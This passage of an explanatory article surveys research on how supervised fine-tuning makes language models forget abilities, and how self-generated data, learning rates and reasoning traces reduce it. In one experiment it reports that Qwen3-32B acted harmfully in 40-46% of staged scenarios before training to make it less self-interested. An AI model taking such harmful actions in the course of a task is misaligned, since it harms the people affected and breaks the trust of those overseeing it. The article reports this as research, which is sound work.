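This is also hard to reconcile with the account in *RL's Razor*, because the original model's correct answers come from the distribution that worked best in the toy task. A likely reason for the difference is that a few answers per question represent the whole distribution poorly. Two passes over the same few responses can teach the model those exact responses, and the measured divergence was indeed large, at 39 nats compared with 4 for reinforcement learning. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but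 the model then fell short on the new task, even after ten passes.

In tests with two Qwen models, SFT with answers regenerated at the start of each pass matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task and caused little or no forgetting. It needs much less generation than reinforcement learning, which requires fresh samples at every step. For the hospital, a single batch of the original model's medical answers may not be enough to prevent forgetting, even if every answer is correct.

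### SFT on text from reinforcement learning

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, varied the source of SFT data for jigsaw puzzles. They cut photographs into nine tiles, shuffled them, and trained vision-language models, which take both images and text, to restore the order. The original models solved none of these puzzles. Reinforcement learning taught the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL to solve 75% of them, but this took 27,360 training steps.

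The researchers then used the resulting model to write reasoning and answers for the training puzzles, and ran SFT on the original model with the correct ones. They compared this with SFT on reasoning written by GPT-4o and SFT on answers without reasoning, using the same settings. The old abilities in the table are finding a described object in a picture (RefCOCO), saying whether an object is present (POPE) and answering questions about scenes (GQA).

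| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Puzzles solved | RefCOCO | POPE | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 75 | 89.4 | 86.0 | 60.3 |
| SFT, bare answers | 80 | 32.9 | 16.3 | 21.7 |
| SFT, GPT-4o's reasoning | 78 | 52.5 | 74.1 | 53.5 |
| SFT, half with reasoning and half bare answers | 84 | 26.5 | 75.4 | 51.4 |
| SFT, reasoning after full reinforcement learning | 81 | 81.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
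| SFT, reasoning after one pass of reinforcement learning | 79 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 56.7 |

All the trained models solved about the same share of the 100 test puzzles, but they forgot very different amounts. SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning lowered the RefCOCO score by 37.5 points, while SFT on text from reinforcement learning lowered it by 8.6. Mixing two styles of data didn't help, so variety alone does not protect the model.

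Text quality is also unlikely to explain the difference. GPT-4o's text may have been worse, since it could not solve the puzzles either and the researchers had to give it the answer and ask for a paragraph of planning notes. But the text in the last row of the table came from a model that still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles after one pass of reinforcement learning, so its reasoning can rarely have led to the right arrangement. The researchers paired that reasoning with the correct answers. SFT on this material taught the task as well as SFT on the fully trained model's text, and preserved old abilities at least as well.

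The text from reinforcement learning had low perplexity under the original model, while GPT-4o's text had high perplexity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. It is e raised to the average loss per token, so an average loss of 0.34 gives a perplexity of about 1.4.

Zhang and colleagues suggest why this matters. For a very small training step, learning text A changes the probability of text B by the same amount as learning B changes the probability of A. So if learning the old material during pretraining made A more likely, training on A now should support the old material, or at least interfere with it less. The argument depends on the influence of one text on another staying about the same from pretraining to fine-tuning. It also depends on low perplexity being a sign that the old material made A likely, which need not be true.

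The pattern also held for text. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics from the same collection that Shenfeld and colleagues used. Its IFEval score fell from 80.6% to 64.4% when it trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o, but only to 80.0% when the reasoning came from a model trained with reinforcement learning. It also learned more of the new mathematics from the second model's reasoning, which kept its advantage at all four learning rates the researchers tried.

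For somebody planning to use SFT, the source of the training responses matters more than the choice of algorithm. SFT can cause almost as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if its examples resemble what the original model would write. The compute needed depends on whether they have to do the reinforcement learning themselves. For the 7-billion-weight puzzle model, reinforcement learning took 2,200 GPU-hours, and the SFT afterwards took about 8.

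### The learning rate

Two studies from late 2026 argue that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from the learning rate. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated the experiment where Chen and colleagues had seen the worst forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT matched reinforcement learning on MMLU and lost essentially nothing on other tasks.

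On the chemistry questions, some SFT settings raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 34.6 points while lowering its score on old abilities by only 1.4. This contradicts the trade-off that Shenfeld and colleagues describe for a model of the same size. Choosing the settings by the chemistry score alone would have raised that score by another 2.2 points but lowered the score on old abilities by another 7.1. Neither the training loss nor the size of the weight changes predicted this forgetting, so only testing the old abilities could reveal it.

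The earlier comparisons by Lai and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning, which probably exaggerates the gap between the methods. This doesn't affect Zhang and colleagues' comparison of SFT datasets, since those runs shared the same settings.

Joshi and colleagues found that self-distillation did better than SFT on one of the three tasks they studied. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answers and a copy that has seen the worked solution guides each token. On questions from the American bar exam, with forgetting limited to 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3. On chemistry and tool use, the two methods were about equal.

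In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small Llama models to learn from larger ones, varying only whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text, the direction of the KL divergence, and the learning rate. At the lower learning rate, average scores on old abilities moved by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and which model wrote the text made little difference. Each teacher came from the same model family as its student, so its text was probably much closer to the student's own than GPT-4o's was to Qwen's. The study is therefore weak evidence about data from an unrelated model.

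Nearly all of these experiments used instruction-tuned models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and none started from a model that already reasons at length. In the main experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, the teachers' responses averaged 94 to 135 tokens, far fewer than a long reasoning trace. The mathematics runs in *RL's Razor* used responses from DeepSeek-R1, but the student was learning to reason at length for the first time, in one or two passes. Ren and colleagues found that scores can drop steeply at that stage and recover later, so some of the sharp loss in mathematics may have been temporary.

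## Chat answers from another model that cost a model its mathematics

In May 2026, researchers reported that models fine-tuned on other models' answers to everyday requests sometimes became much worse at mathematics. A little more training on the model's own earlier answers usually restored its performance. The researchers tentatively concluded that the models still had the mathematical ability but had picked up a style of reasoning that they were bad at using.

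### Everyday requests, then mathematics tests

The prompts came from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary chat requests. A teacher model answered them, and a student model was trained with LoRA to reproduce the answers. The students included Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers included the small Llama 3.1 8B and two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Most of the students work through a problem in the answer itself rather than in a separate reasoning trace.

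The team then tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks (IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500 and a set of olympiad mathematics). With 200 problems, chance alone can move a score near 80% by about 5.5 points in either direction, so small losses mean little. The students mostly kept their IFEval and MMLU scores. Scores on MATH-500 and the olympiad problems fell sharply for some pairings but not others, and the drop was larger on the harder levels of MATH-500 than on the easy ones.

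The difference probably comes from the length of the reasoning. An MMLU answer is a single token, while an olympiad solution can take dozens of steps, each of which can go wrong. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and training lowers this to 97%. Its accuracy on one-step questions falls by only two percentage points, but its chance of getting a 50-step solution right falls from 61% (0.99⁵⁰) to 22% (0.97⁵⁰).

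Alpaca includes some simple mathematics problems, which a weak teacher model might have answered badly. The team removed those problems and trained again, but the losses stayed the same.

### A weaker teacher, surprising text and noise

Imitating a less capable teacher may add to a student's loss, but it can't be the whole cause. A student might infer the writer's ability even from chat answers and lower its own performance to match. But Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both stronger. The team fitted a line relating each student's loss to the gap in ability between teacher and student. The line predicted a substantial loss even when the two were equal, and it reached zero only at a gap of 13 points, apparently in the teacher's favour. Most of the relationship came from the Llama models, which are weak at mathematics and tended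 to damage the students that learned from them. Without the Llama models, the correlation fell to 0.389.

The text's perplexity is a more plausible explanation, but it correlated only weakly with the loss in mathematics across the pairings. Zhang and colleagues had found that text with low perplexity under the original model caused less forgetting. The reason may be that a student has to change its weights a lot to fit improbable text, and those changes disturb other abilities. But students trained on lists of numbers lost much less than those trained on the chat answers, even though the lists had higher perplexity. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the lists in response to prompts that gave three numbers and asked for up to ten more of three digits each, with no explanation.

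The number lists show that surprise alone does not cause the damage, but surprise from patterns the student can learn still might. The next number in such a list is close to arbitrary, so the student can learn little from it. Chat answers are surprising partly because of habits that recur in every example, which the student can learn.

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (July 2026), de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B to adopt new attitudes, such as concern for animal welfare. GPT-4.1 drafted every training answer, and then one of several models rewrote it to bring out the reasons. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 73% to 74% on GPQA. After training, it scored 67% to 69% when the rewriter was Qwen3.5-4B itself or a larger Qwen, and 57% to 60% when the rewriter was GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. Scores were lower when Qwen3.5-4B assigned lower probability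 to the text, which is some evidence that training on improbable text causes more forgetting, although the writer changed as well.

In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-32B on answers by Claude Opus and left out of the loss the 5% of tokens that the original model found most surprising. It then scored 63.3% on GPQA, compared with 48.0% when the loss included every token. Both runs used the same answers, so this is better evidence of those tokens' effect than a correlation between models. A few very surprising tokens may cause much of the harm without raising the average perplexity by much. The benefit was smaller when all the weights were trainable, at 56.6% against 50.5% in a single run of each.

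De la Fuente and Conmy did not see the same mathematics result in their smaller model. In the animal-welfare runs, training lowered scores on 400 MATH problems by about the same amount whichever model had done the rewriting. MMLU scores showed no clear difference between the rewriters either, and only GPQA scores did.

Noise in the weights is the easiest explanation to test. If training on another model's text just adds random noise to the weights, the student should get worse in every context. The team put a label in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. Half of the examples had the label for mode A and the student's own answer, and half had the label for mode B and the teacher's answer. After training, the student did worse at mathematics only in mode B, which noise cannot explain because both modes use the same weights.

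Half of this training data consisted of the student's own answers, which may have protected the ability, so an ordinary run without them could still damage it. Even with this mixing, the mathematics suffered wherever the prompt resembled the teacher's half of the data. In the hospital's case, medical questions are easy to tell apart from everyday chat, so a model might keep its old way of reasoning for chat and use the new one for medicine. De la Fuente and Conmy raise the same possibility about their own mixing experiment, but they did not test the model on prompts like the new examples.

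### An unfamiliar style of reasoning

The team's favoured explanation is that the training changed the models' habits: which steps they take, how they break up a problem, when they check a result, and what notation and phrases they use. Qwen models, for example, use headings and typeset formulas in mathematics and often in chat. After training on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, which rarely have either, they stopped using them in mathematics too. Reinforcement learning had rewarded each model for reasoning in its own style, so each had little practice in any other.

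If this is right, starting the model off in its old style should help. The team gave a student that had learned from Llama the opening of a solution written by the original Qwen and let it continue, and its score improved. An opening also gives away part of the solution, which would help any model, so the team gave Qwen's openings to Llama models for comparison. As the openings got longer, the Qwen student's score rose much faster than theirs. The extra gain is hard to explain unless the student could still reason in Qwen's style once it had started.

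Another test used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. The team trained them on the teacher's answers with reasoning switched off, then switched it on for the mathematics tests. Training had not included any reasoning traces, and their mathematics scores fell less. This fits the style explanation, but the two-mode experiment suggests that the models may instead have learned the teacher's habits as part of their no-reasoning mode.

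*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, September 2026) describes briefly fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B-Base on human-written answers to everyday instructions, at a high learning rate. Afterward, the model no longer opened a reasoning trace on its own and solved at most about a third of 221 MATH-500 problems. When Sheikh opened the trace for it, the model solved 95.6%, about the same as before training, so almost all of the loss came from the model no longer opening the trace itself.

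The team also tried to stop the student from learning the style. They placed ten Alpaca questions with Llama's answers before each request during training, then removed them at test time. The student can imitate Llama from these examples, so training needs to change the weights less to produce the style. This reduced the loss of mathematical ability for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek, but helped Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-4B less. Ten questions with answers from a Qwen model never prevented the loss, so the examples had to come from the teacher itself.

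Training on preferred and rejected answers did no such damage. The team suggests that the teacher's style appears in both answers of a pair and cancels out. But this kind of training also taught the students less. It failed to make a Qwen model talk like a pirate. When the team weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model, the student learned some pirate talk but sometimes produced only strings of repeated symbols. A method that changes a model less should also damage it less. In the chemistry experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, however, pairs from other models did cause forgetting.

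Another experiment shows how hard it is to define "style". The team told models to answer like pirates, then trained each model on its own pirate answers with the instruction removed. Mathematics scores fell little or not at all. IFEval scores did fall, because some of the benchmark's conditions directly penalise pirate talk. A strange vocabulary is evidently not enough to harm a model's reasoning. Perhaps the reasoning steps were still the model's own, but then the hypothesis needs a way to identify harmful habits before the mathematics scores are known. Other experiments come closer to doing so by filtering the dialogues mixed into training, or by separating style tokens from content tokens in code solutions.

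### Repair with the model's own answers

The team regards recovery as its best evidence. Each student answered generic chat requests before any training. After the student was trained on chat answers from Llama 3.1 8B and lost some of its mathematical ability, the team trained it on its own earlier answers, and its original performance usually returned quickly. Chat answers contain almost nothing that could teach olympiad mathematics to a model that had lost it. Zheng and colleagues use the same reasoning in their test for spurious forgetting.

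Such a repair can take only a small amount of text. In *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, Xu, Prasanna and Westover (2026) found that the benefit seemed to peak at about 320 answers with a Qwen3-30B student and the same Llama teacher.

Sheikh's main experiment began by training Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. One pass through 8,544 everyday instructions lowered the first model's score to 86.0% and left the second's at 94.8%. With a learning rate three times as high, 20 updates on the same kind of instructions lowered the first model's score to 59.3%. The reasoning trace was again opened for the model in this test.

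Sheikh tried several ways to restore that model:

| Repair after the fall to 59.3% | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding "Wait" whenever the model stopped early, up to 8 times | 41% of the extra loss recovered |
| One update on the original model's solutions to new problems (32 examples) | Score of 84.7% |
| Five such updates (160 examples) | 98% of the gap closed |
| Twenty updates on the original model's answers to chat requests (640 examples) | 98% of the gap closed |

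The gap here is measured from the model that had seen each solution once. Sheikh had decided in advance to count a poor result from adding "Wait" as a sign of lost ability, and the result was poor enough to qualify. Retraining then showed that the ability was still easy to recover. A model that fails to recover through prompting may therefore still recover through training.

Among the 9-billion-weight models, only those trained on the same solutions about eight times broke down. A model that saw a new solution to the same few problems each time did not, so these results don't show that ordinary chat data generally destroys reasoning. Training on another model's text wasn't always harmful either. After one pass over reasoning traces by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 96.3%, slightly above its starting score. However, those traces were mathematics solutions, and they changed the model's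 probabilities very little.

Training on the original model's answers can repair the mathematics but also undo the new lesson, which mathematics scores don't measure. De la Fuente and Conmy measured both effects in Qwen3-32B. They trained the model on 9,963 answers by Claude Opus, with reasoning, to teach it a philosophy of impermanence meant to make it less self-interested. They tested whether it had learned this by counting how often it acted harmfully in staged scenarios. The self-generated data was 2,956 answers to generic requests, with Qwen's own long reasoning. Results are given as percentages.

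| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA-Diamond | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 70 | 40–46 |
| Claude's answers | 48.0 | 2–3 |
| Claude's answers, then generic answers by Qwen | 71.2 | 41.0 |
| Both mixed from the start | 68.7 | 4.0 |

Training on Qwen's answers afterwards restored the GPQA score but erased almost all of the lesson. Mixing them in from the start, as about 23% of the examples, kept most of the GPQA score and most of the lesson. The mixed result is an average of three runs. The repaired model came from an earlier series of experiments, so the exact difference between the last two rows is uncertain, but a change from 4% to 41% is much too large for that alone to explain.

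The benefit depended on which model answered the generic requests. Mixing in Qwen's answers to the 2,956 requests gave a GPQA score of 71.7%, while mixing in Claude Sonnet's answers to the same requests, also with long reasoning, gave 38.9%. This was one run with one outside model, so text from a closer relative of Qwen might do better.

Sheikh found that mixing in even a very small share of text can help when that text exercises the ability at risk. In a round of instruction training at a lower learning rate, replacing 6.25% of each batch (two examples in 32) with the model's earlier mathematics solutions cut the extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1. Sheikh did not try this at the higher learning rate.

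The mixture protects, among other things, the model's ability to finish an answer. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained all the weights of Qwen3-32B on Claude's answers alone, the model gave a readable final answer to about 71% of the GPQA questions, compared with 98% for the original. A longer limit would not have helped, because the model usually answered quickly when it did answer. Mixing in Qwen's own text raised the share to about 96%. But the trained model also scored lower than the original on the questions it finished, so some of the loss came from worse reasoning.

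### Where the ability did not fully return

LoRA leaves the original weights in place, so it might cause only shallow damage by design. To check, the chat-answer team repeated the training on Llama's answers for the students with fewer than 100 billion weights, this time updating all the weights. As before, the Qwen students did badly in mode B, did well in mode A, and recovered fully after training on their own answers. Llama 3.3 70B, however, now got worse in both modes, and retraining on its own answers only partly repaired it.

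The team guesses that Llama 70B has trouble distinguishing its own answers from those of Llama 8B because the two models come from the same family. That would explain why the labels failed to keep the two modes apart but, as the team points out, not why they had worked for the same model under LoRA. The guess also fits poorly with the style hypothesis, which would predict that a close relative's style does the least harm. The simplest explanation may be that full fine-tuning really did overwrite something in this model.

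The team also measured how much ability remained by drawing up to 64 attempts per olympiad problem from Qwen3-30B, before and after training on Llama's answers. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^N chance of solving it at least once in N attempts. The gap in this chance between the original and trained models narrowed as N grew but never closed.

The narrowing is weak evidence that the ability survived. If the original model solves a problem half the time and the damaged model solves it one time in 20, the gap with a single attempt is 45 points. With 64 attempts, the damaged model succeeds at least once 96% of the time and the gap nearly disappears, although the damaged model is still only a tenth as likely as the original to solve the problem on any given attempt. The gap that remained at 64 attempts is more informative, because it must come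 from problems that the damaged model now almost never solves.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably repair the damaged students. The team trained them with GRPO on olympiad problems and also tracked their scores on APPS, a programming benchmark. Only some students recovered, though the team suspects that better settings might have helped. GRPO also can't learn from problems that the student always fails, whereas the original model's answers show the old way of working even if the student can no longer produce it.

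### Features inside the model

All of these tests use a model's writing as evidence of what it has kept. Interpretability researchers try to study the model's internal activity, usually by breaking it into features, which are patterns that tend to occur with something recognisable in the text. A feature might be active at typeset formulas, for instance, or at the point in a solution where the model checks its result.

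To compare two models, researchers train a crosscoder, a network that describes the activity of both models with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The crosscoder has separate output weights for each model, which show how much that model uses each feature. A feature is base-only if its output weights are large for the original model and near zero for the fine-tuned one, and shared if they are large for both.

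*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (2025) applied this method to models that had lost general performance while learning to reason from written chains of thought. Training had repurposed shared features for reasoning and, separately, suppressed base-only features. When the researchers blocked training updates to the shared features, the model did not learn to reason at all. It still learned when they blocked updates to the base-only features instead, so suppressing those features was a side effect that learning to reason did not require.

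They also found the features that matter for reasoning by using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a feature alters the model's predictions. Strengthening those features in the original model raised its performance by 3.46%, which suggests that it already had some of the features it needed for reasoning.

The word "suppressed" fits the idea that forgotten abilities are hidden rather than lost, but these experiments support that idea only indirectly. Steering improved reasoning in the original model, whereas the abilities that fell after fine-tuning were general ones. A direct test would switch the suppressed features back on in the fine-tuned model and see whether its general scores recovered. These experiments also trained models in a different direction from the chat-answer study, where the students already reasoned well and lost some of that ability.

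The labels can be wrong. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that, for a medical fine-tune of a small Gemma model, a common type of crosscoder labeled 246 features as unique to the fine-tuned model. Closer measurement indicated that both models had 235 of them. Another type of crosscoder made no such errors. If the same fault affects base-only labels, some "suppressed" features may still be present in the fine-tuned model. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) also cautions against treating crosscoder features as ground truth. Coverage is limited too. The crosscoders in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), for example, cover only the middle layer of each model.

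*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* offers evidence against the claim that imitation mostly reuses what a model already has. It compares nine reasoning models with the models they came from. The researchers tried to rebuild each reasoning model by switching on, at suitable moments, mechanisms found in the original. This recovered about 76% of the difference in performance for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for those trained on a teacher's traces. Imitation seems to have added much that was new, and new mechanisms could interfere with old ones in ways that a few hundred chat answers would not reverse.

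The direct test has been done for factual recall. Palit and colleagues removed a single direction from each weight update in a pretrained language model that was learning new facts, and its recall of old facts returned. No comparable intervention has yet restored a reasoning model's mathematical ability.

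## Fine-tuning on answers that contain no reasoning

Many datasets that companies and hospitals want to train on contain only questions and final answers, such as a support ticket and its category, or a diagnosis and its code. The people who chose the category or code didn't write down their reasoning. A reasoning model trained on such data can stop reasoning altogether, and so lose the abilities that depended on it.

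### How an empty trace becomes the target

Before training, software converts each example into the model's chat format. Qwen's reasoning models expect a trace between an opening and a closing marker. If the example has no trace, the software writes the two markers with nothing between them, and the model learns to reproduce them along with the answer. Li and Debnath (2026), in *Preserving the trace*, give an example from a bank's customer-support data. The target has nine tokens. Three of them are the empty trace, and most of the rest spell the category, "automatic_top_up". (Both work for Crusoe, a cloud company whose paid service generated some of the study's data.)

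Suppose the original model gives the closing marker a probability of 0.001 because it would normally start reasoning here. That token adds −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9 to the loss, while a category token with a probability of 0.2 adds 1.6. The closing marker is also in the same place in every example, so the model can learn it much faster than the categories.

Other chat formats leave the markers out, and the model learns to start with the answer. Twist and colleagues tried both formats on four reasoning models, using the same 2,674 chemistry questions. The table gives results on GSM8K, which the training data did not cover. Each cell shows the percentage of responses with a complete trace, followed by accuracy.

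| Model | Before training | Trained with empty traces | Trained without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.4 / 95.3 | 60.2 / 79.5 | 96.3 / 96.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 99.6 / 96.5 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 44.9 / 41.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.8 / 85.9 | 100 / 70.1 | 58.6 / 69.9 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 100 / 94.5 | 99.8 / 93.0 | 99.4 / 92.4 |

Neither format preserved reasoning in every model. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron stopped writing traces completely on the chemistry questions in both formats, although their chemistry accuracy rose. The Llama model fine-tuned with empty traces lost about 16 points on GSM8K even though it reasoned on every question.

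One fix is to leave the empty trace out of the loss, so that the model isn't trained to produce it. In Twist and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B trained this way still produced reasoning traces on 81% of the chemistry questions and nearly all of GSM8K, but its chemistry accuracy reached only 43%, compared with 54% under plain SFT.

Li and Debnath had less success. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 900 correct GSM8K answers, and its score fell from 96.5% to 34.5%. When they left the empty trace out of the loss, the score was 32.8%. On the bank's data, the same change did lead the model to produce traces, but 99.7% of them only repeated the answer. Their learning rate was ten times higher than Twist and colleagues', which may partly explain the weaker results. Adding a penalty on KL divergence from the original model brought the GSM8K score back to 96.0%.

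The loss of reasoning need not matter to a hospital that only wants a tool for assigning diagnosis codes. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on 518,116 questions with short answers, mostly diagnosis codes. The models' accuracy at coding real tumour diagnoses rose from 1.4–24% to 41–58%. Using Qwen3's reasoning mode instead of fine-tuning generally gave worse results and took over 100 times as long. However, a model fine-tuned this way may have trouble if new categories are added later. When Li and Debnath trained Qwen on 60 of the bank's 77 categories and tested it on all 77, it scored 68.7%, down from 72.0% before training.

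### Amazon's experiments with Nova 2 Lite

The original model can also write the missing traces. *Exploring self-distilled reasoning for supervised fine-tuning with Amazon Nova* describes a test of this on Nova 2 Lite, a reasoning model sold by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Nova writes a trace for each example, the trainers put it before the reference answer, and SFT trains the model on both. A trace is usually much longer than a short answer, so most of the training text comes from the original model. AWS was testing its own product, and it doesn't report how much results varied between training runs.

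AWS tested three tasks: medical questions (MedMCQA), extracting details from transcripts of congressional hearings (CoCoHD), and reading scanned invoices (Invoice-OCR). In the table, the first number is the score on the task and the second is the score on an unrelated mathematics test. Both are percentages, measured with reasoning switched on.

| Training data | MedMCQA | CoCoHD | Invoice-OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
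| None | 55.4 / 70.0 | 45.0 / 70.0 | 81.4 / 70.0 |
| Answers only | 63.8 / 0 | 61.3 / 6.3 | 88.1 / 9.6 |
| Answers only, then merged with the original model | 60.5 / 8.3 | 59.3 / 70.0 | 82.3 / 70.8 |
| Traces written from the question alone | 66.6 / 67.9 | 55.4 / 73.8 | 86.1 / 67.1 |
| Traces written with the answer in view | 65.7 / 59.6 | 61.3 / 65.8 | 87.9 / 67.9 |

The original Nova scores 12.9% on the mathematics test with reasoning switched off. Most of the drop from 70% to between 0% and 10% would therefore be expected if the model had stopped reasoning, even if it still knew the mathematics. Attaching reasoning traces to the answers prevented nearly all of the drop.

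On the new tasks, AWS reports an average gain of over 6.5% relative to merging, but that figure requires choosing the better kind of trace for each task. With traces written from the question alone, the average gain was 2.7%, and results on CoCoHD were worse than with merging.

It is also unclear whether the answer-only models were trained with reasoning mode on or off. AWS blames the collapse on training with it on, but its results table lists it as off for those runs. AWS's manual, *Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Nova 2.0 on SageMaker HyperPod*, suggests training with reasoning off and switching it on afterwards, but doesn't promise that this will help. If the table is right, that procedure produced the near-zero mathematics scores. Qwen models trained on chat answers kept more of their mathematical ability this way, so whether the workaround helps may depend on the model.

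The attached traces are probably not Nova's ordinary reasoning either. Users can't see Nova 2 Lite's built-in reasoning, according to AWS's *Reasoning capabilities*, and AWS's published prompts call for an explanation in the visible response. These explanations still seem to have been close enough to the built-in reasoning to preserve math performance. Traces from the stronger Nova 2 Pro raised scores on the new tasks but lowered general performance.

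### When only some examples have traces

AWS also trained Nova on 10,000 questions about images and varied how many of the examples had traces. The mathematics score was about 68% when all of the examples had traces, 66.6% when three quarters did, 21.7% when half did, 3.3% when a quarter did, and 2.5% when none did. When AWS added Nova's own traces to the examples that lacked them, the score stayed between about 64% and 72% at every proportion.

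A short calculation may explain the sudden drop. Say a share s of the examples have traces, and nothing in the question shows which ones. If the model starts a trace with probability q, its expected loss on that decision is

−s ln q − (1 − s) ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = s. A model that always picks the likelier option will then reason on every question if s is 75% and on none if s is 25%. AWS's advice that traces on half of the examples are enough contradicts its own result of 21.7%.

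The problem should be smaller if the prompt tells the model which kind of response to give. Qwen3's developers took this approach (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). After reinforcement learning, they had the model answer questions from its earlier training, filtered the responses, and mixed them with examples that had a "/no_think" instruction in the prompt and an empty trace in the response. They used the model's own traces to keep this round of SFT from damaging its reasoning.

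Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) measured the effect of the ratio in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, presented at a student workshop of the ACL computational linguistics conference. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,500 olympiad-level problems with traces and between 375 and 6,000 GSM8K problems with empty traces, using different instructions for the two kinds. The scores below are percentages averaged over three runs of each of three training orders.

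| Thinking to non-thinking examples | 1:4 | 1:3 | 1:2 | 1:1 | 2:1 | 3:1 | 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level problems, thinking | 19.9 | 19.8 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 21.6 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| GSM8K, not thinking | 70.1 | 70.5 | 68.7 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 |

More non-thinking examples lowered the thinking score, but only by two or three points, and it did not collapse even at 1:4. In all three orders, the thinking score was higher at every ratio of 2:1 or above than at any ratio of 1:1 or below. At 1:1, the score was still above the original model's, though Cao and colleagues don't make this comparison for other ratios.

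The order of the examples mattered less. Averaged over the ratios, putting the thinking examples first gave 20.2% on the olympiad-level problems and 68.7% on GSM8K. Putting them last gave 20.8% and 69.2%, and interleaving the two kinds gave 20.8% and 69.5%.

These scores are suspiciously low. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B got only 68.3% on GSM8K, while Qwen's developers report 87.8% for the version that was only pretrained. Cao and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it was inside a box and matched exactly, so some of the differences may come from formatting. The reasoning traces came from DeepSeek-R1, and traces from Qwen3-4B itself might have protected its reasoning better.

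In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 80,000 examples to teach instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models to answer both with and without thinking. Raising the share of non-thinking examples left accuracy in thinking mode largely unchanged. A Qwen2.5-7B base model trained on a 5:4 mixture of reasoning traces and non-thinking examples scored 86.1% on MATH-500 in thinking mode, compared with 86.7% for one trained only on traces. The mixture contained over 40,000 traces, compared with 1,500 in Cao and colleagues' data, so the number of traces may matter more than the ratio.

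### When the trace and the answer disagree

Attaching the original model's traces works smoothly only if they lead to the reference answers. Lenz and colleagues found an entry in the Mainz records that shows what can go wrong. The question is which code fits "renal tumour of the right kidney", and the reference answer is C64, the code for a malignant tumour. Suppose the original model writes this trace:

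*The description gives the organ but doesn't say whether the tumour is malignant. C64 would be right for a malignant tumour and D30.0 for a benign one. Since this is unknown, the code for uncertain behaviour fits best, which is D41.0.*

The reasoning is sound, but whoever entered C64 presumably had the rest of the patient's file. If the trainers put this trace in front of C64, the model learns to reach one conclusion and then give another. This may have happened often in Amazon's experiment. AWS describes no step for removing mismatches, and Nova originally answered only 55% of the medical questions correctly, so many of the traces written from the question alone probably led to a wrong option. Accuracy on those questions still rose, so some contradictions evidently don't prevent improvement, but they could partly explain the weaker result on CoCoHD.

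Discarding the mismatches avoids the contradiction but removes the examples that would teach the model the most. Li and Debnath had three strong models attempt each of 7,809 bank requests twice, and none of the six attempts found the right category for 1,002 of them. Most of these depended on the bank's own conventions, which a model can learn only from the bank's data. If a smaller original model answered for itself, even more examples would probably be discarded.

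The trainers can also generate more traces until one reaches the reference answer. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 47% with six attempts and 97% with 32. But for the kidney tumour, a trace can reach C64 only by guessing, for example by assuming that most such tumours are malignant. Qwen's developers faced a similar problem when they collected traces from an earlier model, QwQ-32B, for the first stage of Qwen3's training. They removed responses that had wrong answers, were clearly guesswork, or contained reasoning that didn't match the final answer. When QwQ kept failing, people checked its responses by hand.

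When the model is shown the reference answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it, it produces a trace for almost every example. In Amazon's tests, training on these traces gave better task scores than training on the others for CoCoHD and invoices, but lower mathematics scores after training on MedMCQA and CoCoHD. Here the model would have to invent a reason to call the tumour malignant, and training on such traces can also do harm.

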